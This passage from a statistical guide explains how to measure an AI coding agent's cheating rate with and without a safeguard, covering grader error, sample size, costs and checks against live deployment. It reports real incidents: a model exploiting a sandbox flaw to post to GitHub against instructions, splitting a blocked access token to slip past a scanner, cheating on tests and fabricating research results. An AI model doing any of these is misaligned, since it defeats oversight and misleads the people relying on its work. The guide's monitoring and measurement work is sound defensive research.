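| Runs flagged | 12 | 60 |
| Expected real cheats among them | 2 | 50 |
| Expected false alarms among them | 10 | 10 |
| Corrected cheating rate | 0.13% | 3.1% |

Most of the flags in the protected arm are false alarms, even though the grader wrongly flags only one honest run in 200. The same problem arises in content moderation when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections wrong.

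The correction changes the difference proportionally less than it changes the protected rate. Equal false-alarm rates nearly cancel in the subtraction, so correcting for missed cheats accounts for most of the increase from 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The ratio between the arms changes much more. Removing the safeguards appears to make cheating five times as common based on the raw rates, and 25 times as common based on the corrected ones.

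That ratio is very uncertain. If people check 1,000 honest runs and find five false alarms, the grader's true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.2% and 1.2%. The true cheating rate in the protected arm could then be between zero and about 0.55%, even before allowing for chance in the 12 flags. The corrected difference stays close to 3.0 points throughout that range, as long as the false-alarm rate is the same in both arms. A tester should therefore report the difference and avoid saying that the safeguard prevents a precise percentage of cheating.

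#### Using human review efficiently

Human reviewers can remove false alarms by checking every flagged run, which in the example is 72 runs out of 4,000. They would confirm about 2 cheats in the protected arm and 50 in the other. The tester then has to correct only for missed cheats, by dividing both counts by 80%.

Measuring how many cheats the grader misses is harder. At 80% sensitivity, it misses about 13 cheats among the 1,940 unflagged runs in the unprotected arm. Reviewing 300 of those runs at random would turn up about two, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The tester can also try the grader on transcripts in which people have already confirmed a cheat. This only works if those cheats resemble the ones in the study, because a grader that flags every edited test may still miss most special-casing.

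*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also uses a null test, a comparison between two samples that should not differ. For a shadow run, the tester could run the protected arm twice on 500 of the tasks and grade both sets of runs as if they came from different arms. A clear difference would reveal a fault in the procedure, such as a model update between the two sets.

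### When the grader is less accurate in one arm

If the grader's accuracy differs between arms, the measured cheating rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. In the next table, the safeguard has no effect, and the agent cheats on 3% of tasks in both arms.

| Grader's accuracy | Flagged, safeguard active | Flagged, safeguard absent | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both arms | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0 |
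| Sensitivity 60% with the safeguard, 80% without | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| Specificity 99.5% with the safeguard, 98.5% without | 2.9% | 3.9% | 1.0 points |

Sensitivity could easily differ in this way, because an agent that can't edit locked tests may special-case them instead, which is harder to recognise. A one-point difference in specificity distorts the estimate more than a 20-point difference in sensitivity, because specificity applies to the 97% of runs that are honest.

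Applying the same correction to both arms makes the problem worse. In the last row, dividing by 0.795 raises the false effect from 1.0 to 1.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake in comparisons between two models. The correction divides any mismatch between the models by Youden's J, so the error is larger when the judge is poor. J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

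In one of Fiedler's tests, two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A shared correction gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one, though biology was the worse of the two subjects that Fiedler examined in detail. A cheating grader with a J of 0.8 is far more reliable than this judge, but the difference to be detected in a shadow run is also much smaller.

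Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval. A tester can do the same for the two arms. An interval that includes zero doesn't justify using the same correction for both arms, because a small calibration sample can't rule out a harmful difference in J. Checking every flag solves the specificity problem. To estimate sensitivity, the tester needs confirmed cheats from both arms, including the forms of cheating the agent switches to when the safeguard blocks it.

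### How many tasks a study needs

The number of tasks depends on how often the outcome changes between arms. Let p₀₁ be the expected share of tasks with cheating only when the safeguard is absent, and p₁₀ the share with cheating only when it is active. Medical researchers use the following formula to compare two methods on the same cases, for example in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental trial protocol:

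n = [ 1.96 √(p₀₁ + p₁₀) + 0.84 √(p₀₁ + p₁₀ − (p₀₁ − p₁₀)²) ]² / (p₀₁ − p₁₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size (the test's power). In the example, p₀₁ is 2.7% and p₁₀ is 0.3%, so the tester needs about 410 tasks, or 820 runs.

If all the rates are ten times lower, the number of tasks needed rises to about 4,100, because the numerator falls by a factor of about ten but the squared difference in the denominator falls by a factor of 100. A study that divides the effect into prevention and deterrence will usually also need more tasks, because each part is smaller than the total.

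Detecting an effect takes fewer tasks than measuring it precisely. With 410 tasks, a result of 2.4 points would have an interval from about 0.7 to 4.1. An owner who only wants to know whether the safeguard has any effect could stop there. If the owner would keep the safeguard only for an effect of at least 1.5 points, 410 tasks are too few and the full 2,000 are barely enough. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

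The formula also assumes independent tasks and accurate labels. If clustering makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, the study needs 2.25 times as many tasks. The expected rates are guesses until someone has run a pilot, and a small pilot gives only rough estimates, because with 100 tasks the tester would expect about three changes in outcome.

### What a count of zero means

When cheating is rare, a study may find none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cheating in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so if no cheating is seen, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 0.3%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, which is called the rule of three.

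An agent that does 100,000 tasks a month would cheat 300 times a month at a rate of 0.3%. Finding no cheating in either arm of a 1,000-task study therefore doesn't show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every case. If it doesn't, the limit has to be divided by the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of cases it catches. The limit rises to about 0.38% at 80% sensitivity and to 1.5% at 20%. A tester who doesn't know the sensitivity can't make this correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of agents that carry out transactions for users, and found one that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It argues that a rate of zero from a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate without independent human checks.

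A rate of zero also can't be the denominator of a ratio. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of runs, so no cheats in 2,000 runs becomes a rate of 0.025%. The ratio can then be calculated, but the 0.025% comes from the added 0.5 and doesn't measure the agent's behavior.

#### OpenAI's detection threshold

Before looking at GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur above a certain rate. They made three assumptions to decide how common a behaviour must be for their search to find it reliably.

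1. The search finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.
2. At most ten new kinds of behaviour exist.
3. The chance of missing any of them should be at most 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each.

With about 700,000 samples, the threshold is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. A behaviour that common would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, nearly seven times lower, because it assumes that one occurrence is enough and covers only one kind of behaviour.

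The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 1% for an arm with 2,000 runs. A shadow run of that size can measure the kinds of cheating its grader already checks for, but it could easily miss a new kind that occurs in one task out of 500. The ten-occurrence assumption is also untested for most behaviours. Williams and colleagues' evidence for it is one retrospective success, with calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

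### What a study costs

The cost of a shadow run has five parts:

total = tasks × reconstruction + runs × (agent + simulator + grader) + reviewed runs × human review

At invented prices per run of $3 for the agent, $1 for the tool simulator and $0.50 for the grader, 4,000 runs cost $18,000. Rebuilding 2,000 tasks at $5 each adds $10,000. Reviewing the 72 flagged runs and 328 others at $20 each adds $8,000, which brings the total to $36,000.

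The published cost of running the agent varies widely. Among the cheaper examples, *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports $166 for 300 web tasks with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-6.1 Sol, and about $800 with another agent program and Claude Opus 4.7. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists $715 to $935 for one pass through the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. In *Video2World* (2026), where coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, a run costs about $6 with GPT-6 Astra and $14 with Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.

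Long tasks can cost far more. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research and development, estimates an average cost of $3.90 per task for LongCat-2.0 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent, reports costs of about $50 per simulation with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus.

| Source | Agent cost per run | Agent cost of 4,000 runs |
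|---|---|---|
| *WebArena-Pro* | $0.55 to $2.67 | $2,200 to $10,700 |
| Shi and colleagues | $1.43 to $1.87 | $5,700 to $7,500 |
| *Video2World* | $6 to $14 | $24,000 to $56,000 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | $3.90 to $89.90 | $15,600 to $360,000 |
| *FutureSim* | $50 to $150 | $200,000 to $600,000 |

These prices are for benchmark tasks, and some include retries, so they are only a rough guide to what a company's own work would cost. Cost also depends on the software around the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. The owner's bills for the live agent are a better starting point than these figures.

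Grading is cheap by comparison. *WebArena-Pro* spent less than $4 on judging 300 tasks with a small open model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) spent about 60 cents per task to have Claude Opus 4.7 check benchmark tasks for faults, which takes about as much work as grading a transcript carefully.

Realistic simulation can cost much more than the invented $1 per run. Ahlqvist and colleagues had to let the simulator in a comparison condition run for 235 turns instead of 30 to match the budget of their strongest version of critique refinement. If a method like critique refinement raised the simulator's price from $1 to $8 per run, the 4,000 runs would cost $46,000 instead of $18,000.

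The price of reconstruction determines whether repeats are worthwhile. If R is the cost of rebuilding a task and P is the cost of one run in each arm, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to repeat each task about

K = √( σ²R / ω²P )

times in each arm. Suppose σ² and ω² are equal and a pair of runs costs $9. If rebuilding a task costs $5, one run per arm is best. If it takes a developer's time and costs $36, two are better.

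### Ways to reduce the cost

The table compares four ways to save money on the example study. The costs exclude reconstruction and review.

| Plan | Cost of the runs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 tasks in full, in both arms | $18,000 | (baseline) |
| Start at recorded decision points | Up to $900 | Misses changes in how often the agent reaches them |
| Share each run until the safeguard would block something | Up to $9,450 | Works only for a silent failure |
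| Oversample risky tasks | $7,800 | Gives an imprecise answer if the risk score is poor |
| End runs when the outcome looks predictable | $13,800 | Wrong predictions can differ between arms |

#### Late starts

Suppose 200 of the 2,000 recorded tasks contain a decision point, about three-quarters of the way through. Running both arms from each decision point takes 400 short runs. Each short run makes only the last quarter of the calls, but later calls cost more because the model processes the whole history again at every call, and that history keeps growing. If that processing made up the entire cost, the last quarter of the calls would account for 44% of the cost of a full run. At that share, each short run costs $2.25 including the grader.

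Starting runs late saves a lot of money, but in the earlier example of failing tests, it measured 35 extra cheats per 1,000 tasks instead of the true 47. Running 200 tasks in full in both arms would cost $1,800 and would show any large change in how often the agent reaches the decision point.

If the safeguard fails silently, the tester can use a form of late start without this bias. Since the agent can't tell an inert safeguard from an active one before the first block, the tester can run each task once with the inert version and save a snapshot at the first command that the working safeguard would have stopped. The tester then continues the run from the snapshot twice, once with the block and once without. A run that never reaches such a command counts for both arms. If 100 of the 2,000 tasks reach one, the study needs 2,000 full runs and 100 partial ones. The two arms are now the same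 run up to the snapshot, so the tester loses the first-attempt check, but can confirm separately on a small sample that the inert safeguard is convincing.

#### Risk-based sampling

Suppose a risk score flags a tenth of the traffic, and that tenth contains five-sixths of the tasks whose outcome changes. Sampling about 350 tasks from the flagged group and 515 from the rest, then weighting each group's result by its share of traffic, gives the same 0.38-point standard error as drawing 2,000 tasks at random. This takes 1,730 runs instead of 4,000.

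If the score were useless, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error with the same 865 tasks would be about 0.69 points. The estimate for ordinary tasks depends on only about three changed outcomes, so the usual interval is unreliable for that group.

Grader errors need weighting too, because the sample contains a larger share of risky tasks than the deployment does. If the grader makes more mistakes on those tasks, its average accuracy will be lower in the sample than across the deployment. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* warns that this difference makes the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate. The tester can avoid this by measuring the grader's accuracy within each group and correcting each group's rate before combining the rates.

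#### Stopping early

Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would succeed or fail at its task. When either classifier's confidence was high enough, they ended the run and recorded the predicted result. This cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% across three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, cutting 26% of the steps cut 33% of the text that the models had to process, because the last steps have the longest histories.

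The shortcut changed each agent's measured success rate by one to two percentage points on average. That hardly matters for ranking agents whose scores are far apart, but the effect measured in a shadow run may be only 2.4 points. The errors probably wouldn't cancel between the two arms, because the old logs used to train the predictor come only from protected runs. Shi and colleagues also predicted success at the task rather than cheating, and an agent can look certain to fail shortly before it edits the tests.

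A simple time limit has a similar problem. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 difficult tasks. The models found 42% of their solutions after the first hour and 21% after the second. GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of its solved tasks within an hour, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's median was 141 minutes. If cheating also tends to come late, for example after honest attempts have failed, a one-hour limit would miss much of the cheating by some models and little of the cheating by others.

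Ending a run after its first completed cheat does not bias a count of tasks with at least one cheat. But it saves very little, since only 72 of the 4,000 runs contain a flagged cheat, and it loses any record of the agent undoing the cheat later.

Stopping the whole study as soon as the result looks convincing creates a different error. If the tester checks after every 400 tasks and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test, a useless safeguard will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time. To allow for early checks, the tester has to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter test at each one.

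## Checking the estimate against live deployment and reporting it

The protected arm of a shadow run repeats tasks that the live agent has already done under the same safeguard, so its cheating rate should be about the same as the rate in the live log. Comparing the two rates takes little extra work because the live transcripts already exist and only need grading.

The tester should draw the shadow and live transcripts from the same tasks and use the same grader for both. The transcripts also have to be equally detailed. Many live logs are less detailed than a sandbox's, so a cheat that the agent later undid may appear only in the sandbox's. Before attributing a gap between the shadow and live results to the simulation, the tester should cut the shadow transcripts down to what the live log contains and grade them again.

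The tester should also decide in advance how large a gap to accept. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example of how to judge this. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 write new replies to its own ChatGPT conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the real replies. The median gap was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. By OpenAI's calculation, most of the gaps for disallowed content were no larger than chance alone would usually produce, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were.

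### What a match establishes

A match between the protected arm and the live log supports the choice of tasks, the grader and the parts of the environment that a protected agent reaches. It doesn't validate the unprotected arm, where the agent can reach situations that never occur in live work. For example, if the tool simulator wrongly rejects test edits, the protected arm will still match the live log, because every such edit fails under the safeguards anyway.

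For a silent failure, the first-attempt check can also be used to compare the inert arm with live work. If the share of tasks with a first attempt is 2.1% in both, only what happens after that attempt remains unchecked. After an open removal, the agent sees different instructions from the start, so the unprotected arm has no live counterpart.

### How well OpenAI's simulations forecast live rates

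Williams and colleagues changed the model instead of a safeguard, so they could check their forecasts against live traffic after the new model was released. Across 60 pairings of deployment and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

A high correlation between forecast and live rates is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the 20 published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, but reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives about 0.87.

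Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test built from real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). In three of the prompts' six misses, neither model produced any extremist content, so the result was a tie. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

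The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates overall. It scored better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suspect their simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when rates change little. Small effects found in a shadow run therefore need more scrutiny than large ones. Comparing two simulated arms removes any bias they share, and OpenAI now compares new models with old ones this way.

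#### The preregistration and its corrections

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publishing their forecasts and statistical tests in advance. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they filed new forecasts from a more realistic simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had weakened the forecasts from the challenging prompts. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse guide than they were.

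The table shows the p-values for each version, where a low value is evidence that the simulation forecast better.

| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last value is below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The test also covers only nine categories.

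The scoring rule gives most weight to large errors in common kinds of misbehaviour, so a few categories determine how the simulation compares with the previous model. The simulation did much worse than the previous model on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences nearly cancel. Almost 90% of the simulation's remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking.

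#### The largest miss

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the fake searches mentioned earlier. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, that means about 250 cases instead of the expected 12. The forecast also suggested a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate had more than tripled.

Because Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on both its own and GPT-5.2's conversations, the ratio of the live rate to the forecast splits into two factors:

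live ÷ forecast = (live ÷ simulation on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulation on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ simulation on GPT-5.2's)

The first factor measures errors in the rebuilt environment, and the second measures the effect of using older conversations. For calculator hacking, their product is about 21. Since the second factor never exceeded about 2.5, the first must have been at least 8. Even with the right conversations, the simulation would have found no more than about four cases per 100,000.

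The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck. A shadow run draws its tasks from the deployment it studies, which avoids most of the error from older conversations. A gap between its protected arm and the live log therefore mainly measures the error from the environment.

### Evidence from agents at work

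For the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI again simulated its coding agents' work for its own staff. It took recorded sessions from GPT-5.5 and an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It then had GPT-5.5 and the final GPT-5.6 Sol each write the last turn of every session, using simulated tools. A monitor rated these new turns from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking.

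In a simulation with tools, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although both rates were low. OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's real internal use, where it also caught the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. This is the closest evidence that such a simulation can predict changes in how agents behave at work, but it supports the predicted change between two models more than the predicted rates. The test was also easier than a true forecast, because some of the recorded sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

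Live use can also reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack. The task's public instructions asked for results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox that let it post them to GitHub. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a scanner blocked an access token, the model split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled it later.

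OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these incidents. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

This replay resembles a shadow run, except that it adds safeguards instead of removing them. It shows whether the safeguards detect bad actions, but not how much they reduce the number of bad actions. OpenAI notes that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier misbehaviour, either by chance or because the rebuilt environment is imperfect. Some replays would therefore have gone better even without the new safeguards, so measuring the reduction would require also replaying the same tasks with the old safeguards.

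### When the protected arm doesn't match

In the invented study of 2,000 tasks, the agent cheated on 0.6% of tasks with the safeguard and 3.0% without it. Suppose the agent cheats on only 0.3% of live tasks with the safeguard, and the grader's labels are correct. The shadow run's rate with the safeguard is then twice the live rate, and the tester has to decide what this implies for the 3.0% estimate without it.

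| Correction | Unprotected rate | Effect of removing the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 2.4 points |
| Proportional (halve both rates) | 1.5% | 1.2 points |
| Additive (subtract 0.3 points from both) | 2.7% | 2.4 points |

The proportional correction would be right if the sandbox doubled the number of tasks that give the agent a reason to cheat, for example because simulated tools fail too often. The additive correction would be right if the sandbox created a few extra chances to cheat that the safeguard doesn't cover, since these would add the same amount of cheating to both arms.

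The live log can't show which correction is right, because both give exactly 0.3% in the protected arm. They differ only in the unprotected arm, which has no live rate to compare against. The true unprotected rate may also lie outside the range from 1.5% to 2.7%, since the unprotected arm can have errors that the protected arm doesn't.

The proportional correction is also very imprecise. The 0.6% comes from only 12 cheats, so allowing just for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.05%. The corrected unprotected rate could then be anywhere from about 0.9% to 2.9%, even if the other two rates were exact.

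A better response is to read the 12 transcripts and look for the cause. If six of the cheats came after a simulated tool failure that doesn't happen in live work, the tester can fix the simulator and rerun both arms. If the tester finds no cause, the report should give both corrected figures.

### Relaxing the safeguard in a few live tasks

An owner could measure the unprotected rate directly by switching the safeguard off in a small random share of live tasks. Companies that screen payments for fraud face the same problem, because they never learn whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes the solution used at the payments company Stripe.

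Stripe's software gives each payment a risk score. In Manapat's simplest version, it blocks payments that score above 50 but lets a random 5% of them through. In his made-up example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Since Stripe let through only one in 20, about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments must be fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through. The software therefore catches about 80,000 of the 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

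Letting fraud through on purpose costs money, so Manapat recommended setting a budget for it. He would spend most of the budget on payments just above the cutoff, where the software is least certain, and very little on those with the highest scores. Letting through so few of the highest-scoring payments makes the estimate less stable. If Stripe lets through one in 10,000 of the riskiest payments, each fraud it lets through counts as 10,000, and Manapat saw the estimates jump whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window.

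He also warned that the random choice has to apply to independent events. Someone with a stolen card may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe should allow or block the whole checkout session. With an agent, the owner should switch the safeguard off for a whole task. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the owner should make one random choice for the whole series.

In the invented study, relaxing the safeguard on about 1,000 real tasks would usually be enough to tell an unprotected cheating rate of 1.5% from one of 2.7%. Using real tools and users would also remove simulation errors. But the owner should expect 15 to 27 completed cheats in real work, compared with three with the safeguard on.

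Live relaxation may be acceptable if each cheat does limited harm that someone can undo. An edited test meets this condition if a person checks the finished code before anyone uses it and the agent doesn't know about the extra check. Live relaxation is unacceptable if a single cheat could leak a password, delete the only copy of some data or harm people outside the company. It is also unacceptable if the safeguard is what keeps the agent contained, because an agent that escapes its sandbox can cause harm far beyond its task, whereas Stripe can limit its losses by limiting the payments it lets through.

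An owner can relax the live safeguard on low-risk tasks only and compare the resulting cheating rate with the shadow run's unprotected rate for the same kind of task. A match would be the most direct evidence available that the unprotected arm is realistic. It would not prove that the shadow run's estimate is also accurate for high-risk tasks, which may involve different tools and ways to cheat.

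### What a report should state

A reader should be able to tell which deployment the estimate describes and redo the main calculation. The table uses the invented study as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Employees' requests to the internal coding agent, 1 to 28 September |
| Agent | Model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning setting |
| Comparison | Monitor active, against monitor removed and no longer mentioned |
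| Definition of cheating | The written rule, with examples of borderline cases |
| Counts | Completed cheats in 12 of 2,000 tasks with the monitor and 60 of 2,000 without it |
| Difference | 2.4 points (95% interval 1.6 to 3.2), before correction |
| Live check | 0.3% in live work, 0.6% in the protected arm |
| Corrected unprotected rate | 1.5% or 2.7%, depending on the assumption |
| Grader | Error rates in each arm and the number of runs that people checked |
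| Awareness | Share of runs that the agent's model classified as tests, in each arm and in live work |
| Missing data | Tasks that could not be replayed, and runs stopped in each arm |
| Changes of plan | Date of each change, and whether anyone had seen the results |

The counts matter because a percentage change doesn't show how few events it may depend on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated internal coding work, with counts of 34 and 73 in the same 54,218 tasks. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it is only 0.07 percentage points.

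Totals can also hide an opposite change in one kind of cheating. Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, so a report should give separate figures for each kind.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. In the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

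### When an estimate is out of date

OpenAI warned in its GPT-5.5 system card that such estimates reflect "a particular point in time". Several events should lead the owner to repeat the study, or at least stop relying on the old number.

- **A new model or version.** OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart, and the rate of serious flags in its simulation fell by about half from one model to the next.
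- **A change to the agent's instructions, tools or memory.** OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach could be more pronounced when the system prompt emphasised persistence.
- **A change to any safeguard.** If a second safeguard starts to block the same kind of cheating, removing the first will have less effect than before.
- **A change in the work.** Giving the agent to a new team or connecting it to a new service can create chances to cheat that the sample didn't contain.
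- **A new way to cheat.** An incident that the grader would have missed means that both arms may contain undetected cases.

Changes to the measuring software also make old and new results hard to compare. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after release because it had changed its simulation so much in the meantime. For Astra, it also tracked 11 kinds of misalignment, up from six. A tester who keeps a working copy of the old simulator and grader can run both versions on the same tasks and measure how much of a change in the results comes from the software.

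The estimate can become outdated even while the live rate stays steady. Suppose a new version of the model tries to edit the tests twice as often, and the safeguard blocks every extra attempt. Completed cheating would stay at 0.3%, but the rate expected without the safeguard would double. The owner should therefore track blocked attempts too, and repeat the shadow run after a model update even if neither figure has changed, because an agent deterred by visible oversight may make no attempts in live deployment.
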